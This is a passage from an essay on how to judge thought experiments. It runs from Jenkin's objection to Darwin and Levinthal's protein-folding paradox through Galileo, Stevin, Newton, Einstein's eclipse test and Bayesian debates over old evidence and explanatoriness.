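The revised case avoids much of the difficulty. If many wolves are faster than average, fast wolves can mate with each other, and two parents with the same advantage pass on all of it even when inheritance blends. Animal breeders rely on this when they pair their best males with their best females. According to Radick, Darwin thought the struggle for existence had a similar effect in nature because it removed most of the inferior mates. *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* recounts that Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, also accused Jenkin of confusing single variations with the kind that natural selection normally acts on.

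Blending would still be a problem in the long run, because if all offspring fall halfway between their parents, the differences within a population shrink and natural selection has less and less variation to act on. In 1930 the mathematician Ronald Fisher argued that this had forced Darwin to assume a constant supply of new variation, which Darwin attributed to changes in the environment.

But inheritance doesn't work by blending. In an 1866 paper, Gregor Mendel described crossing yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones. The first generation had only yellow seeds, but about a quarter of the seeds in the next were green. Whatever made the seeds green had passed through a yellow generation without being diluted. We now call such units of inheritance genes.

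Jenkin's example has a very different result if the sport's advantage comes from one gene and a single copy is enough for the full effect. Ten thousand survivors make five thousand couples, and each couple needs 200 young to produce the next million. (Jenkin gave his sport only 100. Correcting this gives it more descendants, but under blending their advantage still halves each generation.) About 100 of the sport's 200 young will inherit the gene, and each will be twice as likely to survive as an ordinary animal. On average, two of them will live to breed, then four in the next generation, then eight. After ten generations, about nine hundred of the ten thousand survivors will carry the gene.

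Jenkin himself had worked out that if all of a sport's descendants kept its peculiarity in full, they would soon replace the old species. But he thought this contrary to ordinary experience, and said that such an animal would amount to a new creation, which was not what Darwin had proposed. So he understood what would follow if inheritance didn't blend, but he wrongly believed that it did.

His point about the first generation still holds. In his example, a new sport dies without breeding 49 times out of 50, whatever the mechanism of inheritance, and a useful mutation may have to occur many times before it spreads. Mendelian inheritance removes the second obstacle, which was that the descendants of a sport that does breed would lose its advantage. Mendelian inheritance also helps explain common variation. Schlaepfer and Weber credit Fisher with proving that it can produce the small, continuous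 differences that Darwin relied on, and that natural selection can in theory change how common genes are.

Radick rejects the view, held by some people, that Darwin's theory was unworkable until Mendel's work rescued it, which is half of the myth in his title. He points out that breeders had changed domestic animals a great deal by accumulating small advantages, so something had to be preventing those advantages from disappearing, even if nobody knew what it was. That seems a fair reply, because a scope test can rely on the fact that a process works even if nobody can explain why. Without an explanation, though, Darwin had no general answer to a critic who presented a calculation.

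### Levinthal's proteins

The biologist Cyrus Levinthal made another calculation of this kind in 1969, and it has held up better than Jenkin's. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which most scientists assumed was the shape with the lowest energy. On one account, the chain twists at random until it happens to reach this shape.

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids. Its shape depends on about 450 angles, 300 of them rotations along the chain and 150 in the side groups attached to it. Schlaepfer and Weber reconstruct the next step by allowing each of the 300 rotations ten positions, which gives

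10 × 10 × … × 10 (300 times) = 10³⁰⁰ shapes

Proteins fold within a few seconds. Levinthal estimated that in this time a chain could try at most about 10⁸ of its 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. So random search can't explain how proteins fold as fast as they do.

The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Karplus (1997) assumes that a chain of 100 amino acids has only 10⁷⁰ possible shapes and that each takes a hundred-billionth of a second to try. The search would still take about 10⁵² years.

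The calculation assumes that nothing guides the chain towards its correct shape, so it rules out only an unguided search. Karplus mentions that people have called this assumption the "golf course" model. The correct shape is like a single hole in a flat green, where nothing steers a rolling ball towards the hole. But a real chain may well be guided, because some local arrangements of its parts have less energy than others. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) analyse a simple model in which the wrong local arrangements have slightly more energy. A difference of only a few times kT, a standard measure of the energy of random motion at a given temperature, shortens the search to a biologically realistic time.

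A combination lock shows why small hints help so much. A lock with 300 ten-digit dials has 10³⁰⁰ combinations, and nobody could open it by guessing. But if every dial clicked when it reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 3,000 tries. The hints in a protein are much less reliable than clicks, but they also let the chain get parts of the shape right separately.

Levinthal drew a similar conclusion. He suggested that nearby amino acids quickly form stable arrangements, which then guide the rest of the folding. He also thought that the final shape need not be the one with the lowest energy. Schlaepfer and Weber go further and say that the assumption about lowest energy must be wrong. This doesn't follow from the calculation, because a guided search could still end at the lowest-energy shape, as Levinthal allowed.

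His calculation fits Kuhn's description well, since it exposed a failure and suggested what to change. We learn less when a theory passes a test of this kind. Schlaepfer and Weber give the example of Francis Crick, who reasoned in the 1950s about how DNA, which has four chemical "letters", could specify the 20 amino acids in proteins. A code with two letters for each amino acid would have only 4² = 16 words, so it could not work. A three-letter code would have 4³ = 64, more than enough. But a four-letter code, with 256 words, would also have passed the test, and it took laboratory work in the 1960s to establish that the real code uses three.

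### A checklist for scope tests

1. State what the theory is supposed to explain, with quantities if they matter. "Proteins fold" is much easier to explain than "proteins fold in a few seconds".
2. Check that the theory's own essential features produce the outcome, and that the story hasn't borrowed its result from some other process.
3. Follow the process past the first step. A wolf that survives the winter still has to find a mate, and its advantage has to last for many generations.
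4. Look for anything that works against the outcome, and estimate how strong it is.
5. Ask how well anyone has established each background assumption, and run the test again if one of them changes.
6. If the theory fails, reject only the version that failed. A small change, such as a slight bias in a random search, may be enough to save the rest.
7. If the theory passes, conclude only that it could explain the fact, and ask which rival theories would pass too.

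## Judging whether a thought experiment bears on a theory's truth

A theory can pass every test of what it can explain and still be false. But some thought experiments give a reason to accept or reject a theory, even though the thinker has observed nothing new. The thinker may derive a contradiction from the theory, as Galileo did; apply something people already know from experience, as Stevin did; or describe an effect and argue that the theory explains it best, as Newton did.

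### Galileo's tied stones

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo attacked the view that bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight, which he attributed to Aristotle. On this view, an iron ball of a hundred pounds dropped from a height of 100 cubits, roughly 50 metres, would land before a one-pound ball had fallen a single cubit. Fowler, in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, reproduces the passage, which is a dialogue. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, argues as follows:

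1. Every falling body has a natural speed, which only a push or some resistance can change.
2. Heavier bodies have higher natural speeds. This is the claim under attack.
3. Suppose that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small one with a speed of four.
4. Tie them together. The small stone holds the large one back and the large one hurries the small one along, so the pair falls at less than eight.
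5. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by step 2 it falls at more than eight.
6. It can't do both, so step 2 is false.

Simplicio, who defends Aristotle, protests that the small stone adds weight to the large one. Salviati answers that a stone presses on another only when something stops it from falling freely. Expecting it to press during free fall, he says, is like trying to strike a man with a lance while he runs away as fast as you chase him.

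Galileo also wanted to show that large and small bodies of the same density fall at the same speed. A version with equal stones shows this, though step 6 doesn't. If v(w) is the speed of a stone of weight w, and a tied pair never falls faster than its faster stone or slower than its slower one, then two equal stones fall at the same speed tied together as they did apart, so v(2w) = v(w). Tying on a third gives v(3w) = v(w), and so on. A hundred-pound ball is a hundred one-pound pieces, so it falls no faster than one of them.

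The notation contains an unstated assumption that a stone's speed depends only on its weight. A large steel ball sinks through honey faster than a small one, so "heavier bodies fall faster" is true of steel balls in honey and can't be self-contradictory. In honey, the argument fails at step 5. Two small balls on a long thread sink hardly any faster than one would alone, while a single ball of the same total weight sinks much faster because it has less surface for the honey to drag on. Air has a similar but much weaker effect. Salviati admits that the larger ball lands two finger-breadths ahead, but asks Simplicio not to use that gap to defend Aristotle's claim of ninety-nine cubits.

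Galileo refuted the claim that a body's speed of fall depends only on its weight and increases with it, which is how he presented Aristotle's view. To conclude that all bodies would fall together if nothing resisted them, a reader has to assume that no other property makes a difference. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, points out that logic doesn't guarantee this. Red things might have fallen faster than blue things, and Galileo's argument wouldn't rule that out, because tying two red things together doesn't make them redder.

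Palmieri (2005) finds it unclear whether Galileo ever went through this thought experiment. That matters to historians, but anyone can check the steps, no matter who thought of them.

### Stevin's chain

We can easily imagine Stevin's closed chain setting itself in motion and going round for ever. The idea contains no contradiction, and we reject it only because of what we know about the world. The physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach called this "instinctive knowledge", which people pick up from experience without having to put it into words.

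Stevin needs the premise that the chain can't start by itself and keep gaining speed. Experience rules out such a chain, since anyone could use it to drive a mill without another source of power. This premise is narrower than "perpetual motion is impossible", because a chain that someone pushed on a frictionless block would slide forever, and no law of physics forbids that.

With that premise, Stevin's case also gives a numerical result. Suppose that one slope of the block is two metres long and the other is one metre. The longer slope holds twice as much chain, and the two sides balance. Two kilograms on the long slope will therefore balance one kilogram on the short slope. In modern terms, the pull along a slope of height h and length L is

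pull = weight × h/L

The weight of the chain on each slope is proportional to L, so L cancels, and the pull is the same on both sides.

Stevin's thought experiment is a strong truth test because the evidence for its main premise, that perpetual motion is impossible, doesn't depend on slopes. Everyone who has tried to build a perpetual motion machine has failed. The argument would be circular if people believed the premise only because they had watched chains on blocks. His result is also easy to check approximately with two smooth ramps and a pulley.

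### Newton's bucket and Mach's reply

Newton's bucket begins with an effect that anyone can observe. When a bucket half full of water is released on a twisted rope, the bucket turns at first while the water stays still and flat. Gradually the water catches up, and once the two are turning together, its surface has risen at the sides and sunk in the middle. The surface is flat when the water moves relative to the bucket and curved when it doesn't, so motion relative to the bucket can't cause the curve. Newton concluded that the water was rotating relative to space itself, which he called absolute space.

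But the water also rotates relative to the ground and the stars. Newton removed both in another case, a universe that contains only two spheres joined by a cord. The cord is under tension, but the spheres don't move closer together. Newton's explanation is that they are rotating, and space is the only thing left for them to rotate relative to.

Both cases are inferences to the best explanation, so a critic can suggest a different explanation or deny that the effect would occur. Mach did some of each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed that the two spheres would move towards each other, and that if a very thick, massive ring rotated around a stationary bucket, the water would climb the sides. Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, mentions a version in which the bucket's walls are several leagues thick (a league is about three miles).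 An ordinary bucket might fail to affect the water only because it contains so little matter. If so, rotation relative to all the other matter in the universe could explain the curved surface without absolute space.

Brown thinks that Mach challenged the effect rather than Newton's explanation of it. This is right about the spheres but doesn't quite fit the bucket, because nobody denies that the water climbs. There, Mach disputed an unstated assumption that the water would behave the same way regardless of what other matter, if any, was around it.

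Mach replied with a counter thought experiment, for which he had no more evidence than Newton had for the spheres. Nobody can empty the universe or spin a bucket with walls several leagues thick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a counter thought experiment to a defence lawyer's story, which needs only enough plausibility to raise a reasonable doubt. By this standard Mach succeeded, because he only had to show that Newton hadn't established his conclusion. But he did not show that the stars make the water climb. A counter thought experiment does still need some plausibility, and Newton could have ignored one in which invisible spirits pushed the water up the sides.

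### Where the knowledge comes from

Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments fits Stevin well. He holds it because he knows of no other way to get from old knowledge to new without losing the truth. If he is right, the result of a thought experiment deserves only as much belief as its premises and inference can support. The argument may be informal, and some of its premises may never have been stated before. The details people picture don't affect the argument, so Galileo could just as well have used a brick and a pebble.

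Norton gives an example of how little picturing something proves. An imagined electric motor turns a generator, whose current feeds back into the motor, and a shiny brass wattmeter shows surplus power. However clearly someone pictures the needle moving, they haven't refuted the conservation of energy.

Brown's claim concerns only a small number of thought experiments, and Galileo's is his favourite. Galileo had no new data when he moved from Aristotle's theory to his own. His theory isn't a truth of logic either, since the speed at which bodies fall might have depended on their colour. Brown concludes that Galileo gained knowledge of nature that went beyond what he had learned through his senses.

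Brown explains how this could happen by starting with mathematics. He thinks that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of us, and that mathematicians can perceive some of them with the mind's eye. He also thinks that a law of nature is a relation between abstract properties, which exist independently of the things that have them. If people can perceive mathematical objects, they may also be able to perceive laws of nature, and a good thought experiment may let them do so. He doesn't claim that this kind of perception is any more infallible than eyesight.

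Brown's main difficulty is telling when this perception has worked. Norton illustrates it with pairs of thought experiments that have opposite results. The spear at the edge of the universe is supposed to show that space can't be finite, while a case of Aristotle's is supposed to show that it can't be infinite. Aristotle imagined an endless pointer turning about a centre, and an endless straight line off to one side. When the pointer is parallel to the line, it doesn't cross it, but as soon as it turns any further, it does. There is no first angle at which it crosses. It can't be 10 degrees past parallel, because the pointer was already crossing at 5, and the same is true of any other angle. So the pointer never crosses the line, which is absurd.

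On Norton's view, at least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad inference, and we can look for it. Aristotle's argument falsely assumes that if the pointer ever crosses the line, there must be a first angle at which it does. There needn't be one, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. Someone who relies on having *seen* that the universe is finite has no premise or inference to check.

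Brown replies that people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work. Norton answers that they did know when their eyes would fail, for example in the dark or at a great distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the entry that Brown co-wrote, suggests that intuition has similar conditions, since somebody who is drunk or not paying attention probably won't intuit much of value. This doesn't help much, because drunkenness also impairs argument and presumably doesn't explain why the two sides of the ancient dispute disagreed. Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, also objects that Brown's theory applies to so few thought experiments that it largely leaves the general question unanswered.

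Norton has rewritten every thought experiment he has examined as an argument, but this doesn't prove that they were arguments to begin with. Brown compares this to how we judge size. We can see at a glance that one person is bigger than another. If somebody showed that the bigger person always contains more molecules, it wouldn't follow that we judge size by counting molecules.

He adds an example from mathematics, a picture that proves

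1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

A staircase of small squares has one square in the first column, two in the second, and so on up to n. A straight line from the bottom corner to the top corner cuts off a triangle, which is half of an n-by-n square and so has an area of n²/2. The n half-squares above the line add n/2, so the total is n²/2 + n/2. With four columns, that makes 8 + 2 = 10. The traditional proof uses mathematical induction, which shows that the formula holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Brown has often asked audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, and about half say they do.

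But Norton claims both that a thought experiment *justifies* its result only as far as the corresponding argument does, and that people who carry one out are in fact going through an argument. Brown's comparison threatens only the second claim, which is about psychology. Norton defends that claim by saying it would be a strange coincidence if thought experiments gave people some other access to the truth and yet never took them further than an argument could. Besides, the staircase corresponds to an argument about areas, which doesn't need induction.

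Psychologists may yet find that Norton is wrong about how people think. But only his claim about justification matters for judging a thought experiment, and that claim seems right.

### Einstein's lift and the 1919 eclipse

Astronomers could check what Einstein inferred from his accelerating lift. If gravity and acceleration affect light in the same way, then light must bend near any heavy body. Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, calculated by how much. A ray that passes a body of mass M at a distance Δ from its centre turns through an angle of

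α = 2kM/(c²Δ)

where k is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For a ray that just grazes the sun, he got 0.83 seconds of arc. A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree, so this is about the width of a fingernail seen from two and a half kilometres away. A star next to the sun should appear that much further from the sun's centre than it really is. Such stars are visible only during a total eclipse, and Einstein urged astronomers to look, even if his reasoning struck them as adventurous.

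In 1915 he completed general relativity, and the predicted angle doubled:

α = 4kM/(c²Δ)

The *Introduction to Volume 9* of The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein gives the new figure as 1.7 seconds of arc and attributes the old one to the equivalence principle alone. Elsewhere in the collection, Einstein explains the change by saying that half of the bending comes from the sun's Newtonian attraction and the other half from the way the sun curves the space around it.

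An observer in a small lift would not notice the curvature, because space is very nearly flat over such a short distance. A ray that passes the sun crosses a much larger region, and the effect adds up. When Einstein extended the lift result to calculate the bending near the sun, he in effect assumed that ordinary geometry holds along the whole ray. That assumption was false, but it affected only the size of the bending he predicted, and the thought experiment's conclusion that gravity bends light was correct.

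Astronomers tried to measure the effect before Einstein corrected the figure. Erwin Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. If he had succeeded, he would presumably have found about twice the shift Einstein was then predicting, and some people might have taken this as evidence against the whole idea.

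British astronomers finally got their chance on 29 May 1919, when the sun was in front of an unusually bright group of stars. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) describes expeditions to Sobral in Brazil and to Príncipe, an island off West Africa. The astronomers wanted to distinguish between three possible shifts at the edge of the sun: none, 0.87 seconds and 1.75 seconds. The middle figure is essentially Einstein's from 1911, with slightly different values for the quantities in the formula. It is also what Newton's law of gravity implies if light has weight like ordinary matter. So merely detecting a shift would have supported the conclusion Einstein drew from the lift, without showing that he was right and Newton was wrong.

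| Telescope | Measured shift at the sun's edge | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 seconds | ±0.12 |
| Príncipe | 1.61 seconds | ±0.30 |
| Sobral, larger telescope | 0.93 seconds | Not stated with the result |

A probable error of 0.12 means accidental errors have an even chance of being smaller than 0.12. The first result is about two probable errors from 1.75 but more than nine from 0.87. The Príncipe result also fits 1.75 better, but it is much less decisive and comes from only two photographs, taken through cloud. The remaining result is close to 0.87. A badly shaped mirror had distorted that telescope's images, and Dyson and colleagues gave the result little weight because they thought a systematic error had spoiled it.

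Earman and Glymour (1980) stress that these results were not clear-cut. They add that William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had reported on measurements from the 1918 eclipse, which he believed definitely ruled out Einstein's value. Dyson and colleagues considered the American measurements too inaccurate to decide between the three possibilities. In 1919, the case for 1.75 depended partly on which telescope to trust. Dyson and colleagues' choice was defensible because the 4-inch lens had given better images on a larger scale. Later measurements with radio telescopes have agreed with general relativity to well within one per cent.

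The eclipse confirmed only part of the theory. General relativity also predicts that sunlight will be slightly reddened, and at the time most astronomers who had looked for this thought their measurements contradicted it. Dyson and colleagues said that if the disagreement proved final, Einstein's theory would need considerable changes, although they considered his law of gravitation established.

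### Four checks for a truth test

1. State every premise, including any that enter only through the picture. Once somebody has written down that Norton's imaginary generator produces more power than the motor uses, it is obvious that the surplus was there from the start.
2. Ask what supports each premise apart from the thought experiment itself. A careful calculation doesn't make up for a false premise, as with Jenkin's objection to Darwin, which relied on blending inheritance.
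3. Check that the conclusion follows, and that it claims no more than the premises support. The principle of equivalence implies that light bends in a gravitational field, but it takes more than that to calculate the angle at the sun.
4. Look for a rival case with the opposite result. If it is as well supported as the original, neither gives much reason to believe its conclusion until somebody finds a fault in one of them.

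Norton has a pair of cases about a helicopter that is good practice for the last check. A rotor that pushes a mass m of air downwards every second, at a speed v, produces a lift of mv. Double the rotor's radius and it sweeps four times the area, so at the same rate of turning it moves 4m and the lift is 4mv. Now halve the rate of turning. This halves both the speed of the air and the mass moved each second, so the lift is

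2m × v/2 = mv

That is exactly what it was at the beginning. If we keep doubling the size and halving the rate forever, we seem to end up with an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds up a helicopter.

In the rival case, a small rotor stands still and produces no lift. Doubling its size any number of times makes no difference, so an infinitely large rotor that stands still produces no lift either. Norton finds the fault in the first case, where every rotor in the series moves some air, but the motionless rotor at the supposed end of the series moves none, so it produces no lift.

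## Deciding how far a possible explanation should change belief

Darwin's wolf thought experiment may convince someone that natural selection could produce a new variety. It may also give them reason to be more confident that natural selection did produce one, depending on what they knew beforehand. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much a successful scope test should change their confidence.

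### A murder before noon

*Bayes' rule* gives the probability that a theory should have once we learn some fact. We take the theory's probability beforehand, multiply it by how probable the fact would be if the theory were true, and divide by how probable the fact was overall:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is the theory, E is the fact, P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the *prior*, the theory's probability before we take E into account.

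Suppose that someone has murdered a rich man in his country house, and a detective gives the theory that his nephew did it (H) a prior of 0.2. The doctor reports that the man died before noon (E). The nephew ate breakfast in a distant town that morning, and the detective doesn't know whether any train could have got him to the house before noon. Leaving the time of death aside for the moment, she thinks that such a train is as likely as not. She also estimates how probable a death before noon would be in each case:

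- 0.8 if the nephew is guilty and there was a train, because the servants were out all morning
- 0 if the nephew is guilty and there was no train, because he would have arrived too late
- 0.2 if somebody else is guilty, whether or not there was a train

The detective now opens a railway timetable and follows the nephew in her imagination from the breakfast table to the front door. This is a scope test, since it checks whether the theory could explain the time of death. To see its effect, we can picture a thousand murders that match her estimates exactly:

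| | Nephew guilty | Somebody else guilty |
|---|---|---|
| There was a train | 100 murders, 80 before noon | 400 murders, 80 before noon |
| There was no train | 100 murders, none before noon | 400 murders, 80 before noon |

Before she opens the timetable, she knows only that the man died before noon. That happens in 240 of the thousand murders, and the nephew committed 80 of those, so the probability of H is 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. P(E | H) is 0.4, halfway between 0.8 and 0, so P(H | E) = 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.24 = 1/3.

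If she finds that there was a train, only the first row is left. It contains 160 deaths before noon, and the nephew is responsible for 80 of them, so the probability of H rises to 1/2. If she finds that there was no train, it falls to 0. She can't expect the test to favour the theory on average, though. Two-thirds of the deaths before noon are in the first row, so she has a 2/3 chance of ending at 1/2 and a 1/3 chance of ending at 0, which averages to the 1/3 she started with.

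The result is different if the doctor hasn't yet reported. The nephew is guilty in 100 of the 500 murders in the first row, so finding a train leaves the probability of H at 0.2. The probability that the man died before noon rises from 0.24 to 160/500, or 0.32. If the doctor then says that the man died in the afternoon, the probability of H now drops to about 0.06, whereas without the timetable the same report would have lowered it only to about 0.16.

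Rival explanations matter just as much. Any murderer might have chosen a morning when the servants were out, so suppose that a death before noon also has a probability of 0.8 if somebody else is guilty. Once the detective knows the time of death, but before she checks the timetable, the probability of H is then only 1/9. Finding a train only brings it back to its prior of 1/5, because the time of death is then equally probable whether or not the nephew is guilty. The detective would do better to look for evidence against the rival explanations. If she could show that nearly all the other suspects were abroad, and so cut their figure from 0.8 to 0.05, the probability of H would rise to 0.8. *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (Eva and Hartmann, 2019) defends a general view of this kind, on which a hypothesis gains support when we become more confident that nothing else accounts for the known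 evidence.

How much a success is worth also depends on how doubtful it was. Go back to the original estimates and let m be the probability that the detective gave to a train before she counted the time of death. H then stands at

m / (1 + m)

until she opens the timetable. This is 0.09 if m is 0.1, and 0.47 if m is 0.9. A success takes H to 1/2 either way, so someone who already expected a train learns very little. In the same way, a Victorian pigeon breeder, who had watched selection at work for years, probably had less to learn from Darwin's imagined cases than a reader who doubted that selection could do much at all.

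All this assumes that the detective reads the timetable correctly, and thought experiments in biology are usually harder to get right than timetables. Suppose she would find a real train nine times out of ten, but would mistakenly find one three times out of ten when there was none, perhaps by reading the Saturday column. A success should then raise m only from 0.5 to 0.75, and H only to 0.43.

### Evidence that everyone already had

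The calculation has a problem. The detective already knew when the man died. If she is certain of E, then P(E) is 1 and so is P(E | H), and Bayes' rule gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun slowly shifts in a way that Newton's physics could not fully explain. Astronomers had known about the shift for decades when Einstein found that general relativity accounted for it. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) remarks that this supported the theory much more than some new evidence did. Yet a fact that everyone already knows apparently can't support any theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this *problem of old evidence* in 1980, and Mercury's orbit is the usual example.

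There are two puzzles here, and only the second matters for scope tests. The first is why the shift still counts as evidence for relativity a century later. The second is why Einstein was right to become more confident when he found the explanation.

In 1983 Daniel Garber suggested that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that his theory implied the shift. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of learning, because it assumes that a rational person is *logically omniscient*, meaning that they already know everything their beliefs imply. Garber dropped that assumption. He proved that someone can consistently be unsure whether H implies E, and that learning of the implication can raise the probability of H even if E is already certain. But he did not say when the probability should rise.

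Richard Jeffrey tried to fill the gap in the same year. He assumed, roughly, that a theory doesn't become less probable when we learn that it settles whether E happens. He pointed out that Newton was convinced his theory of gravitation had consequences for the tides before he knew what they were, and he counted this in the theory's favour. Sprenger thinks Jeffrey confused a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. That seems right, because a theory that has definite implications for many subjects is worth developing but also has more ways to be wrong.

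Sprenger's own solution needs three conditions:

1. If H is true and accounts for E, then E is certain or at least very probable.
2. If H is false, learning that it would have accounted for E makes E neither more nor less probable.
3. If H is true but doesn't account for E, then E isn't too probable.

He illustrates the second condition with Steven, who has had to cancel a skiing trip and mentions that if he were going, he would soon buy a new winter jacket. Since we know that he isn't going, this gives us no reason to change our minds about whether he will buy one. When all three conditions hold, learning that H accounts for E makes H more probable, even though we already knew E. The detective's estimates of 0.8, 0.2 (with or without a train) and 0 meet the conditions, and the timetable raised the probability of H from 1/3 to 1/2.

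Sprenger takes the probabilities in these conditions to be the beliefs of a scientist who understands the theories well but doesn't know the full record of observations, since they can't be the beliefs of somebody who is certain of E. He thinks scientists often make such judgements, for example when they review a paper and ask how surprising its result would be if the theory were false. The detective did the same when she put the chance that the man died before noon at 0.24, although she knew he had.

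Philosophers haven't settled on this solution. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, doubts that the beliefs of someone who doesn't know E can help, because we need to explain how an insight raised the confidence of scientists who did know E. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson published another solution in 2015, which, like Sprenger's, covers theories that make a fact probable without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both solutions are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, claims that no approach like Garber's can work, but that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. The critics mostly disagree about how to represent the support that a theory gets from old evidence, so it would be strange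 to conclude that Einstein had learned nothing in favour of his theory.

An important exception in practice is a theory designed to explain E. Its designer already knows that it explains E, and so can't become more confident in it by discovering that it does. If the detective had started with the timetable, looked for any relative with a suitable train, and suspected the nephew because he had one, she couldn't count his train as further evidence against him. Sprenger adds that an explanation gives more support the more surprising it is, which fits what happened in the murder case as m got smaller.

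### What is left of the separation

Lennox held that scope tests have a proper role in science, which Schlaepfer and Weber quote him as calling "independent of empirical support of a theory's truth". This is correct when nobody has yet observed the fact in question. It is too strong when the fact is old evidence, meaning it is already known, because finding that a theory could explain such a fact is often a reason to think the theory more likely to be true. Darwin's readers already know that wolves differ from one another and are well suited to hunting. If a reader doubted that natural selection could produce such animals, and the imagined case removes that doubt, the reader should become somewhat more confident in the theory.

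The separation also fails if the theory includes its own mechanism. "The nephew did it" could be true even if there was no train, since he might have killed his uncle in the afternoon. But "the nephew did it before noon, having come by train" is false if there was no train. If the second theory has a prior of 0.2 and the train has a probability of 0.5, finding that there was a train raises the theory's probability to 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, before the doctor says anything. "Natural selection produced these wolves" is also a theory of this kind, because it is false if natural selection can't produce wolves.

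Whether a theory could explain something and whether it is true are different questions, but an answer to the first can be evidence about the second. People go wrong when they treat a successful scope test as enough to make a theory nearly certain.

### Whether being an explanation adds anything

So far, the detective has changed her mind only because she learned how probable the theory made the time of death. Some philosophers think she should also give the theory credit for *explaining* it. William Roche and Elliott Sober disagree. Let X be the claim that, if H and E were both true, H would explain E. Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, hold that

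P(H | E and X) = P(H | E)

so once we have taken account of E, learning X should change nothing. They say that E *screens off* X from H.

Roche and Sober's main example is about smoking. Suppose a large survey finds that 20 per cent of all people were heavy smokers before they were 50, compared with 70 per cent of people who got lung cancer after 50. You hear that Joe, who wasn't in the survey, got lung cancer after 50, so you put the probability that he was a heavy smoker at 0.7. Then you learn that if he did smoke heavily, the smoking would explain the cancer. Roche and Sober say you should stay at 0.7, since the survey already gives the right figure for people like Joe.

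The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that a gene might cause both the cancer and the desire to smoke. On this view, Joe's smoking wouldn't explain his cancer, but the probability that he smoked, based on the survey, would still be 0.7. But persuading people to stop smoking should make lung cancer less common if smoking causes it, and should make no difference if Fisher was right.

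Roche and Sober also deny that a theory should have a higher prior because it would explain a lot. The theory that Joe smoked heavily would explain a lot if he had lung cancer and much less if he didn't. If we don't know whether he had it, we don't know which amount to use in setting the theory's prior.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston replied that Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit did raise the probability of his theory. They also argued that an explanation can make a belief more stable without making it stronger. Their example, which appears again in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, is an urn that holds a thousand "x-spheres". Tom and Sally see someone draw five blue ones and five red ones at random, and both put the probability that the next will be blue at 0.5. But Sally also knows that x-spheres explode if anyone stores the two colours in unequal numbers. If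 the next ten are all blue, Tom should change his estimate, while Sally should attribute the run to chance.

Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, answer that Sally's belief is more stable because she knows about the explosions, and that having an explanation adds nothing further. They argue similarly about Einstein that, if we drop the assumption of logical omniscience, learning that a theory implies a known fact can support the theory, but the support comes from the implication rather than the explanation. McCain and Poston respond that knowing about the explosions *is* having an explanation. They agree that Sally shouldn't count it twice, and say that the screening-off test "amounts to a prohibition against counting the same facts twice".

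Other critics attack the smoking example itself. Climenhaga, in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, argues that the equation fails even where we have survey data, and that in such cases E makes H more probable only if there is an explanatory connection between them. This is somewhat plausible, because if we knew that smoking and cancer were unrelated and that the survey's figures were a fluke, Joe's cancer would be no evidence about whether he smoked. Roche and Sober could reply that we would then be rejecting the survey's figure for people like Joe, so the probabilities would have changed along with the explanation. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, also contends that Roche and Sober's argument fails and that explanation has a special role in supporting theories.

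The dispute matters less for scope tests than it may seem to. Roche and Sober accept that someone who isn't logically omniscient can learn from working out what a theory implies, and McCain and Poston accept that nobody should count the same support twice. The detective can therefore raise the probability of H to 1/2 when she finds the train, but she shouldn't raise it again because the nephew's journey is a satisfying story.

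### Stories that fit everything

Gould and Lewontin thought that adaptationists accepted explanations too easily. In their view, adaptationists replaced a failed adaptive story with another, and often accepted a story merely because it was consistent with natural selection. A theory that can explain any outcome may look strong because it never fails a test of what it can explain.

Suppose that a feature could have turned out in five ways, each with a probability of 0.2 if theory H is false. H itself has a prior of 0.2, and its supporters have a different story ready for each of the five outcomes. Each story makes its own outcome certain, and they are equally plausible, so each begins with a probability of 0.04. One outcome then occurs. The story that fits it rises to

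0.04 × 1 / (0.04 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2

The other four stories fall to 0, so the probability of H is still 0.2, as it was at the start. Any other outcome would also have left it at 0.2. Someone who remembers only the successful story may think that H made the outcome certain all along, and so wrongly raise the probability of H to about 0.56. People can make the same mistake with the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

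Lennox defends adaptationists on the grounds that it is worth exploring how much natural selection could explain, and this calculation doesn't undermine that defence. But adaptationists have to keep a record of the stories that fail. A biologist who tries to explain fifty features and reports only the thirty successes tells us much less about the theory's scope than one who reports all fifty attempts.

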